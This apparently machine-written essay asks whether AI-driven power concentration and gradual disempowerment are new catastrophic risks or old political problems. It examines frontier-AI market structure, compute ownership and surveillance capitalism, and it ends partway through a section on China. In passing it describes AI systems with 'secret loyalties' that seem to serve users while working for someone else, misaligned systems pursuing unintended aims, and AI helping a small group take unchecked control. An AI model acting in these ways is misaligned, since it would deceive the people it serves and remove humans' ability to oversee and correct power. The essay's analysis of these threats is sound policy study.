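# Are AI power concentration and disempowerment new risks, or old political problems renamed?

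## The two critiques and the claim they dispute

Catastrophic AI risks are ways in which AI could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to civilization. Researchers usually sort them by source. People may misuse AI on purpose, for instance to design a biological weapon. Careless organizations may cause accidents with systems they do not fully understand. A system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Structural pressures, such as a race between companies or states, can push everyone to rush even though nobody wants the outcome. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) uses roughly this division.

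Lists of catastrophic AI risks now often include two political outcomes. In power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain large and unchecked power over everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over their roles, even if no one seizes power. Some critics see both as only familiar worries about monopoly, surveillance, inequality and technocracy (rule by experts or technical systems instead of public decision). Others object that including them turns the study of AI catastrophe into general politics. Defenders answer that every earlier society rested on the powerful needing other people's work and cooperation, and that AI could remove that need.

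### What the two terms cover

In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar writes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But by her figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. She is concerned about a much greater concentration of power, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case as power concentrated in a single country, company or person.

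Hadshar sees three routes to concentrated power, which could combine. A group could use AI to seize a government or another powerful institution, a group could become so rich that it can bypass existing institutions, or most people could lose the ability to understand events well enough to organize against either. In one invented scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, executives of a leading AI company gain power without a coup. They supply the systems that draft proposals for a US government council, evaluate the options and filter what its other members learn. By 2035 the executives could take over the council but don't need to.

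Researchers have not settled how small the group must be. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post announcing the profile, Hadshar reported that some people worry about one ruler or a few, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. People also differ on whether they mainly fear a company head or a head of state. The size of the group affects whether the risk is new, because history has many oligarchies with thousands of members but no clear precedent for a ruler who needs almost nobody.

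The main source on gradual disempowerment is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts it with the sudden takeovers of most AI risk scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer large systems openly, through votes and purchases, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human participation. For example, a government that depends on healthy, productive workers has a reason to pay for clinics whatever the voters want. They argue in six steps that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it replaces human labor and thinking. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had already described an economy run largely by AI, with people enfeebled and dependent on it for basic needs.

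The two terms overlap, but power concentration always leaves some people in charge and includes sudden seizures of power, while gradual disempowerment can end with AI systems in control instead of people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, disputes that the slow process is a separate risk. The author argues that if AI systems serve their owners faithfully, income flows to the people who own capital and they keep their influence, which results in power concentration. For everyone to lose power, misalignment must usually contribute. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all people despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment, but concedes that the mechanism is different, because elites can end up with nearly everything by letting markets and competition run, without anyone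 plotting to take it.

### Three positions

The continuity critique is the view that these risks are long-known political problems under new names. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang put it briefly in an interview with Ezra Klein, excerpted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*: "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism." His answer fits power concentration better than it fits self-replicating superintelligence, which was what Klein had asked about, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

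Critics can draw on many historical examples. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that big companies already sway politics, that wealth already helps its owners shape public opinion, and that industrialization once moved wealth to factory owners. Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, borrows a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that a machine can have political effects simply because it works well. Engineers at the University of California at Davis developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only growers with ample capital could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs were lost. Winner could explain these effects without a separate category for catastrophic technology risk.

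If these are old political problems, they also have old remedies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, acknowledges that AI could disempower people in several ways but predicts that much of the protection will be political, since people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) applies collective bargaining, the main tool of trade unions, to the information economy.

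Chiang's formula is too narrow to cover the whole subject. A head of state who has military AI trained to obey him rather than the constitution is a danger under any economic system. The critique is stronger as a broader claim about politics, that rulers and owners have always tried to escape control and that societies know a good deal about how to stop them.

The dilution critique is the view that counting these outcomes as catastrophic AI risks blurs the category and draws effort from the gravest dangers. Its principle comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone. He told Reed Albergotti, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), that different problems need different thinking and names, though he was talking about biased bank loans rather than power. Albergotti added that an agency that protects workers from physical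 injury would have less capacity for that job if it also had to fight discrimination, retrain people after layoffs and cut carbon emissions. It would also lose support because of political quarrels over the extra tasks. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that AI safety had a broad meaning from the start.

Applied to power concentration, the critique can draw on a premise that has no counterpart in the case of bias, which is that nobody can make a highly capable AI reliably hold any chosen aim. If that is true, a would-be dictator who builds one loses control of it along with everyone else, so it doesn't matter whose AI it is. Misalignment would then have to come first. There is also some evidence that different problems are being grouped together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts,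 lists "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a single entry. Comments on it range from the gap between rich and poor countries to exclusive supply deals and defensive lawsuits over intellectual property. Few of those would be catastrophes by themselves.

Someone who wants more precise terms may still care about the problem they describe. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also urged precision in Albergotti's article, and Hadshar lists the institute among the organizations that have studied power concentration or are interested in it.

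The dependence argument holds that rulers and owners have had to heed people because they needed their work and cooperation, and that AI could end that need. Hadshar argued in her 80,000 Hours interview that labor is a valuable good that nobody can take away from the person who has it. Anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many willing people, so the project can't stray too far from what those people will accept. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. With AI workers, a small group could carry out such projects without the consent of most of the people they would otherwise need.

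With AI, money would also buy more work. A billionaire today has trouble turning wealth into work because people have particular skills and scruples, organizations eventually stop gaining from size, and new workers take many years to grow up. Copies of an AI system need only computing power. *Alignment is not all you need* describes the endpoint, where AI generates all wealth and people therefore have no leverage to secure good treatment.

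The historical half of the argument is less secure than the economic half. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes how modern states came to depend on broad taxation, mass participation in the economy and sacrifice in war, which gave citizens "many ways of making non-cooperation costly". But it also acknowledges that scholars don't agree on a single theory of what caused democracy. If rulers listened to citizens only because they needed them, the end of that need is alarming, but some restraint could remain if law, habit and conviction also constrain rulers.

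### Where the critiques part

Some people hold both critiques, but the two lead to different advice. A supporter of the continuity critique wants antitrust lawyers, unions and constitutional scholars to handle power concentration, and may consider it one of the most serious problems there is. A supporter of the dilution critique wants it off this list, whether or not they think it is important.

The two critiques also need different evidence. History and economics can show whether the causes are old, as the continuity critique claims. The dilution critique, that the category has become too wide, is about how researchers and governments should divide their attention, and the age of a danger doesn't settle that. Germ warfare is older than the computer, yet AI-assisted biological weapons are routinely listed among catastrophic AI risks, while a wholly new danger could be too small or too vague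 to include. The dependence argument therefore answers the continuity critique directly, but it answers the dilution critique only in part, because it gives a reason to think the danger is more serious.

Whether the problem is new affects how neglected it looks. Hadshar knows of a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. She also notes that many more people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general. If AI-driven power concentration is a continuation of an old problem, those people are already working on it, and it is far less neglected.

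### Four tests of newness

A risk can be new in one respect and old in another. Four questions separate the possibilities:

- Is there a cause that did not operate before?
- Does a known cause pass a limit that held in every past case?
- Is the result harder to reverse?
- Do known remedies stop working?

Wholly new causes are hard to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop in which data improves models, better models attract users, and users supply more data, but search engines and social networks grew on similar loops. Hadshar worries about secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that appear to serve their users while working for someone else, but she compares them to human spies. AI that does AI research is a better candidate for a new cause, because it would help design its own successor and could give one developer a lead that rivals never close.

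The dependence argument bears on the question about limits. Printing helped move power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists, but the winners in both cases still needed great numbers of people. For the argument to hold, AI must remove that need, and the need must have existed before. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens, are the obvious place to look for exceptions.

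On reversal, Hadshar argues that AI could block three ways in which past regimes have fallen. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all economic and military work. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. A single world power would have no foreign enemy. Together these would amount to lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. Some of this difficulty is old. Winner had already observed that choices about technology become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, so merely saying that AI power will be hard to undo does not pass the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a suitable standard: concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts either must explain why the available means of correction fail.

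Remedies can fail well before a situation becomes irreversible. Collective bargaining works only if the members have something to withhold. Elections work only if voters can follow events and governments act on the result, and Hadshar describes a world in which change happens too fast for the election cycle while lobbying and misinformation distort the vote. The practical value of the continuity critique therefore depends on whether the old remedies still work. If they don't, knowing that the causes are familiar gives little guidance.

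The test of a new cause and the test of reversal can have different results. Butterick thinks AI only has to amplify existing trends, above all the concentration of capital, so his account fails the first test. But he also fears an irreversible political shift, and if he is right, his account passes the second.

### Partial and full replacement

Much of the disagreement depends on how much work AI takes over. Under partial replacement, AI does many tasks but employers, governments and armies still need people for others. All past automation was partial. Displaced workers often moved to tasks that complemented the machines, and Hadshar accepts that AI could raise the value of human labor for a time if the tasks only people can do become the bottleneck. Under full replacement, which is hypothetical, AI and robots could do nearly all work, including government and military work, more cheaply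 than people.

The two sides hold similar views about partial replacement. Hadshar said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if AI never advanced beyond the systems of that time, she would expect only moderate power concentration, "within the same kind of range as we've seen historically". Her strongest claims, such as the one about strikes, assume full replacement.

Even full replacement can mean either that machines are able to do all work or that they actually do it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Hadshar's profile cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that all labor would be automated until 2116. What machines can do affects workers' bargaining power even before employers use them. An employer who could cheaply replace workers has less to fear from a strike even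 if every worker still has a job, though strikers keep some leverage because installing the machines takes time.

Workers' leverage also does not have to shrink in proportion to the work left for them. A few thousand technicians who keep power stations and data centers running might have more leverage than millions of office workers whose jobs AI can do. A ruler who had automated only the army and the police could stop fearing revolt long before machines could do everything else.

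## How market power forms in frontier AI, compared with platform monopoly

The continuity critique is most convincing on monopoly. A few companies came to dominate search, social networks, online retail and smartphones in the 2000s and 2010s, and economists learned a good deal about how they did it. Some of the same companies now own most of the computing power that AI runs on. If they come to dominate frontier AI in the same way, then the concentration of power will have a familiar origin, whatever it leads to later.

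### How platforms became monopolies

A platform brings different groups together, as Google does with searchers and advertisers. Much of its growth comes from network effects, which make a service more useful to each person as more people join. Anyone who leaves Facebook leaves their friends behind, so a competitor with better software can still fail to attract users. Platforms also pay to be the default. In 2021 Google spent $26.3 billion to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, a setting few people change.

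Large platforms bought young companies that might have become competitors. Facebook paid $1 billion for Instagram in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees. Some also came to control a service that other businesses could not do without. For years Apple's App Store was the only practical way to sell software to iPhone owners, and Apple took up to 30% of each sale. The same problem arose with railroads, and in 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered those that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to admit their competitors on fair terms.

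Even strong platforms can lose market power. In 2025 a US judge rejected the government's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, still had a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube now competed with it for people's time.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, applied the history of platforms to AI in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that since about 2012 AI has improved mainly through more data and computing power, which the big technology companies already had. In 2023 a group of start-ups seemed ready to challenge them. Two years later the main companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two depended on money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The institute therefore sees the success of ChatGPT as strengthening the big technology companies' existing dominance.

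*Artificial Power* also said that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon, which now looks wrong. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The claim about who holds the advantage has held up better, though it is truer of some parts of the industry than of others.

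### Chips and data centers

Many AI developers program Nvidia's chips through its software platform, CUDA, which works only with those chips. Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million developers used CUDA, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft Windows benefited from the same network effect in the 1990s. Programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users, and their programs attracted more users.

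Nvidia is more exposed to competition than Windows was, because its biggest customers can build substitutes. Four or five buyers account for about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own chips at the computing power of almost four million Nvidia H100s, about a fifth of the world total implied by the same estimates. Outside labs long had to rent these chips from Google, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

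Data centers have very high fixed costs, which favor large companies, as they once did in railroads and electric power. Epoch AI reports that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by the spring of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest data center operators (or hyperscalers), have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

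Training a model is also a fixed cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Such costs favor companies with more customers. A company that spends $10 billion on a model and has a billion customers must recover $10 from each, while a competitor that spends the same amount but has a hundred million customers must recover $100 from each.

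Frontier AI labs need more money to get started than any search engine or social network did. Unlike a railroad, which lasts for decades, a model loses much of its value as soon as someone releases a better one, and the lab then has to pay to develop another. The cost keeps newcomers out but doesn't give existing labs much security.

### Cloud companies as investors and competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, some of which also own shares in the labs and develop competing models. The FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By early 2025 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The labs promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement the FTC staff call circular spending.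 One cloud company noted in an internal document that it risked little, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

The sums have since grown much larger. In April 2026, Amazon announced it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, and perhaps $20 billion more later, while Anthropic would spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reports that Google made a $40 billion deal with Anthropic that same week. By October, Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and Kahn notes that it must pay much of this however little its customers use.

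FTC staff found that cloud companies financing AI labs had access to the labs' models and methods, and that one company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Suppliers have financed their customers before. In the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel lent telephone start-ups the money to buy equipment from them, but Lucent didn't run a rival telephone service or get to study its customers' best technology.

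The staff also worried that labs would be unable to leave their cloud providers. OpenAI was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began, and Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. Two of the five commissioners objected to this part of the report. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that readers should skip it or treat it with great skepticism, because a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. He thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the big technology companies, but he also wanted the commission to make sure those companies did not control the challengers.

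Events since then partly support him. The labs no longer depend on a single supplier, though they still depend on a few. By 2026, OpenAI was renting computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic was selling its models through all three major clouds. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, The Decoder reported.

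Investors can own shares in a lab without controlling it. According to Anthropic's *S-1* filing, the shares held mainly by business partners carry no votes on most matters, while a company belonging to the founders gets 50.1% of the general vote. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google, however, can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. An investor with no votes can still have a great deal of influence if the lab needs the investor's next payment.

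### Models and distribution

Network effects are much weaker for models than for social networks. Someone who changes chatbots doesn't lose contact with friends, and many business customers can switch just as easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid by usage, and many of its contracts allow customers to leave with little or no notice. Kahn adds that the company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts.

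Large companies still absorb small ones, but often by hiring the people instead of buying the firm. In 2024 Microsoft hired the head of the start-up Inflection to run its AI division. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back the founder of Character.ai, and he became one of the three leaders of Gemini. Amazon put the former head of Adept in charge of one of its AI units.

Default placement has also carried over from platform monopoly to AI. Google shows AI answers in its search results, and Microsoft has put AI into its office software. Labs without such products reach many customers through the cloud companies' platforms, sometimes on strict terms. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from its models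 on partners' platforms as its own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

An AI model could become a more essential service than an app store ever was. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that AI is an input to other production and can be sold anywhere in the world. A few companies could therefore control much of the world's supply of mental work, and could harm a disfavored company or even a country by cutting off access. Carvalho considers this unlikely but potentially catastrophic, and says it depends on how cheaply competitors can catch up. Railroads and power companies could also cut off customers, but each operated in one region and supplied one service.

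### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. Four companies with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A complete monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

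Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, five leading labs were using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is Musk's lab, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
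| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100 | 2,219 |

Four or five companies of equal size would produce an index of about 2,220. That is high by the American standard but far below the level of a monopoly. The estimates are rough, and if DeepMind is at the top of its likely range, the index rises to about 2,450. Including other labs, such as those in China, would lower it.

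How the market is defined affects the result more than these errors do. The five labs together use only about three-tenths of the world's AI computing power, and much of the rest goes to uses such as advertising systems and to other cloud customers. If the market is measured by chip ownership instead, Google has about 25% and the other four hyperscalers share about 46%. The concentration index must then be at least 1,150, which would count as moderate concentration under the American guidelines.

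The index also treats every company as independent. Google, which owns DeepMind, has invested heavily in Anthropic. If the two labs acted as one, the index for the five would rise by about 1,000 points to roughly 3,220. The higher figure overstates Google's control, because Google has no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but the original 2,220 probably understates how closely the industry's interests are tied. The old tools of competition policy can describe this market, but not from market shares alone.

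### Competition and open models

Prices have fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-4 in March 2023, but $2.50 for the newer GPT-4o by August 2024. A secure monopolist would have little reason to cut prices so far, and Anthropic's filing lists being forced to cut prices as a risk. But low prices don't prove that competition will last, because investors may be paying for them while companies compete for customers.

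Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also add to the competitive pressure. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. A lab that raised its prices sharply would lose customers who can manage with a model four months behind.

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), Widder, Whittaker and West dispute that open AI spreads power. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and adapt them. But building such a model, or running it for millions of people, still takes computing power, data and labor that large companies control. The main tools for programming these models, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google, which benefit when other developers' work fits their systems.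 Companies can also call a model "open" while keeping its training data secret, and use the word to argue against regulation.

Defenders of open models can reply that downloading a model benefits its user even if it leaves the chip market unchanged. The developer can't raise its price later or withdraw it, so a hospital or a small country that runs its own copy is safer from the cutoff Carvalho describes. Both sides are right, because open models weaken the labs' power over customers, but the cloud companies earn money whichever model people run. The supply of good open models depends on someone continuing to pay for their training and give them away.

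### Whether automated research could make a lead permanent

A lab that automates its own research has no close parallel among search engines and social networks. Google learned from its users' searches, but it still needed people to turn what it learned into a better product, and a competitor could hire people too. A lab whose researchers are AIs could run thousands of copies of them, have them design a better model, and then use that model to design the next one. Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, but the work still required engineers.

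Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build ever better AI, as a goal. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that its current models had not crossed the threshold it has set for recursive self-improvement, but that future models may soon reach it.

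In a simple calculation, automating research enlarges a small lead without making it permanent. Suppose that one lab is four months ahead of another and that both make one month of progress per month. The leader then automates its research and becomes three times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken twelve months at the old pace, so the gap in ability has tripled. Once the follower also speeds up, it needs four months to reach the leader's present level, the same time lag as before.

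The lead would last only if the leader used its period of greatest advantage to stop the follower from automating too. It might win so many customers that competitors could no longer afford chips, or it might keep its best models private so that nobody could learn from them. Open-weight models would help little then, because they would still be at least one step behind when a step mattered most. A government could also intervene to help one side.

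Limited computing power would slow the leader down. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research, not for the final training of models. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them on. They might get more from each chip by choosing better experiments, so the shortage would slow progress without stopping it. But the two labs with the most computing power had nearly equal amounts at the end of 2025.

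The ranking of the leading labs has not been stable either. Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' preference for OpenAI's models, though he expected growth to recover. Automation in the labs had not yet given any of them a secure lead, but full automation could.

OpenAI and Anthropic would also each find it hard to pull ahead of their competitors alone, because their suppliers can see much of their technology, invest in their competitors and decide who gets new chips. Google has its own chips, data centers, cloud, lab and products, so if DeepMind were the first to automate research, no outside supplier would have the same power to hold it back.

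## How data and surveillance become power over people

Google paid for its chips and data centers largely with advertising revenue, and its advertising business depends on predicting what people will do. Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for business that collects data about people's behavior to predict and influence it. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) argues that surveillance capitalism has created an unprecedented form of power. If she is right, the continuity critique is mistaken about data, even if AI replaces no more workers.

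### From search records to steering

Zuboff's account begins at Google around 2000. The company used its records of how people searched to improve the search engine, so users got back the value of the data they supplied. After the dot-com crash, investors pressed Google for revenue, and it began using the same records to match ads more closely to searches. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to run and improve its service "behavioral surplus." Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

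Software turns the surplus into predictions, for example that a certain person will probably click on an ad for running shoes. Google then sells advertisers the chance to act on the prediction. Users supply the raw material for this market but don't buy or sell in it. Better predictions need more data and more kinds of data, so companies expanded from searches to cars, homes and bodies. Two University of London scholars studied Google's Nest thermostat and the devices and apps that connect to it, and concluded that a buyer would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

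In the last step, companies steer people's behavior. Zuboff writes that they gradually learned that "the surest way to predict behavior is to intervene at its source." Shops and restaurants paid for the phone game Pokémon Go to send players to their doors. A drugstore chain's chief data scientist described using automated rewards to change what customers do, and thought that changing the actions of even five percent of them showed real power. Another of her examples is a device that shuts off a car's engine when the driver misses an insurance payment.

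These cases involve different kinds of power. A Pokémon Go player can walk past the restaurant, but a driver whose engine won't start has no choice. The engine device guarantees its result using almost no information about the driver, because someone else controls the car.

### Whether the power is new

Zuboff calls the power of surveillance companies "instrumentarian" and contrasts it with totalitarian rule. Totalitarian states used violence and wanted people to believe in a cause. She argues that surveillance companies don't care what people believe as long as people act in ways that earn the companies money. She grants that advertisers have always tried to shape behavior, but the difference she sees is that machines can now watch and adjust it continuously without people noticing.

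She also made an early version of the dependence argument. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its market value peaked at $225 billion by her figures. At the end of 2016, Google was worth $532 billion and had never employed more than 75,000 people. Facebook was worth $332 billion and had never employed more than 18,000. That is about $300,000 of market value per employee at General Motors, $7 million at Google and $18 million at Facebook. She adds that these companies no longer rely on ordinary people as consumers either, because their real customers are advertisers.

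The figures show that Google needs few workers, but the point about consumers goes too far. Google needs billions of people to keep using its services, and advertisers pay to reach them only because they have money to spend. If AI replaced all human workers, a person with no income would be worth very little to an advertiser. Users lack a way to act together, as autoworkers could by striking through a union, so someone who gives up Google alone puts no pressure on the company.

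The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow answered Zuboff in *How to destroy surveillance capitalism*. He shares her alarm but thinks the power comes from monopoly. In a summary published by Boing Boing (2020), he argues that people would believe wrong answers from the dominant search engine because of its dominance, without any mind control. Four or five rich companies can also agree on the laws they want and pay to get them. In his clearest case, the Chinese government used Apple's control over iPhone apps by ordering the company to remove those that protected people's privacy from the state.

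Doctorow still held this view in the fall of 2026. Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way*, reports that Doctorow told a Harvard audience that platforms attract users, betray them to business customers and then betray the business customers too. People come to hate the service but struggle to leave, and the company risks losing them all at once.

Breaking up monopolies might not stop surveillance. TikTok and YouTube, whose competition helped Meta win its antitrust case, also depend on targeted advertising. Companies that compete to sell predictions have a reason to collect more data than their rivals. In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) concluded that surveillance capitalism and monopoly each have harmful features of their own.

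In *Capitalism's new clothes*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects that Zuboff explains how companies profit from behavioral surplus but not how the digital economy as a whole creates value. Without the second explanation, he argues, nobody can judge whether surveillance capitalism is worse than other kinds of information capitalism.

### How well companies can change behavior

Doctorow suspects that the companies exaggerate their influence, and they have an obvious reason to, since they sell influence. Advertising has a history of such claims. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had raised popcorn sales at a cinema by more than half by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for the audience to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data to show anything.

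Zuboff cites a Facebook experiment that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*. For a week, they changed which posts about 689,000 users saw. When they hid some cheerful posts, users wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The experiment shows that Facebook could affect people without their knowledge, but the effect on each of them was tiny.

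A tiny effect can still matter across a large population. If a company can change what 5% of 100 million people do, it influences five million people, which is enough to decide a close election and to be worth a great deal to advertisers. But the company can't count on influencing any particular person, so it has much less control than Zuboff describes.

Chatbots may be better at persuasion, but less because of personal data than her account would suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. In these conversations, training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to personal information about the listener added much less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims and were also less accurate.

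### AI as a product of the surveillance business

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argues that AI came out of the business of tracking people for advertising. Researchers had developed the main techniques of neural networks by the 1980s, but they lacked enough data and computing power. The companies that tracked people built up huge amounts of both. AI then gave those companies new uses for the data, and so a reason to collect more. Whittaker also calls AI a surveillance technology because so many of its uses, from recognizing faces to scoring job applicants, involve classifying people.

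Her history explains AI's funding better than its training data. Advertising paid for much of the research and many of the data centers, but the private records behind the ads, such as what people clicked on, were not the main training data. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built a neural network that set off the AI boom in 2012, and they trained it on about 1.2 million labeled pictures using two gaming graphics cards. Google hired them the next year. Language models learn mostly from websites, books and computer code that people wrote for others to read.

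Zuboff sees chatbots as the next stage of the same business. In an essay for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, she points to Google's opt-in plan to draw personal data from Gmail and its other services, and to OpenAI's decision to test ads in its chatbot. She quotes the campaign group Privacy International, which argues that AI companies showed the same disrespect for personal data when they scraped it from the internet for training.

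In Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, companies collect personal data and use it to influence behavior. A chatbot could do both in one conversation. People tell it about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, often in more detail than they would type into a search box, and it can recommend something in its next reply. But companies can also make money from AI without exploiting personal data. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Whether a chatbot becomes an instrument of surveillance capitalism depends partly on who pays for it.

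Other writers worry more about who controls knowledge than about ads. Shahghasemi (2026), in *Minds at stake*, argues that concentrated control of generative AI deepens existing inequalities of knowledge, and proposes independent audits and democratic oversight. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz describes predictions as commands in disguise in *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of The Maybe's podcast. If an executive says that AI will do your job next year, employers who believe it will buy the product and reorganize around it, which helps the forecast come true. Like the claims of prophets and stock promoters, this kind of prediction depends on an audience that believes the person making it, and it requires no data about anyone.

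### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A government can act on what it learns about people in ways that an advertiser can't. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities control unrest, and whether the authorities' purchases help the companies that make it. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. Among almost three million government contracts, they found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition companies. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

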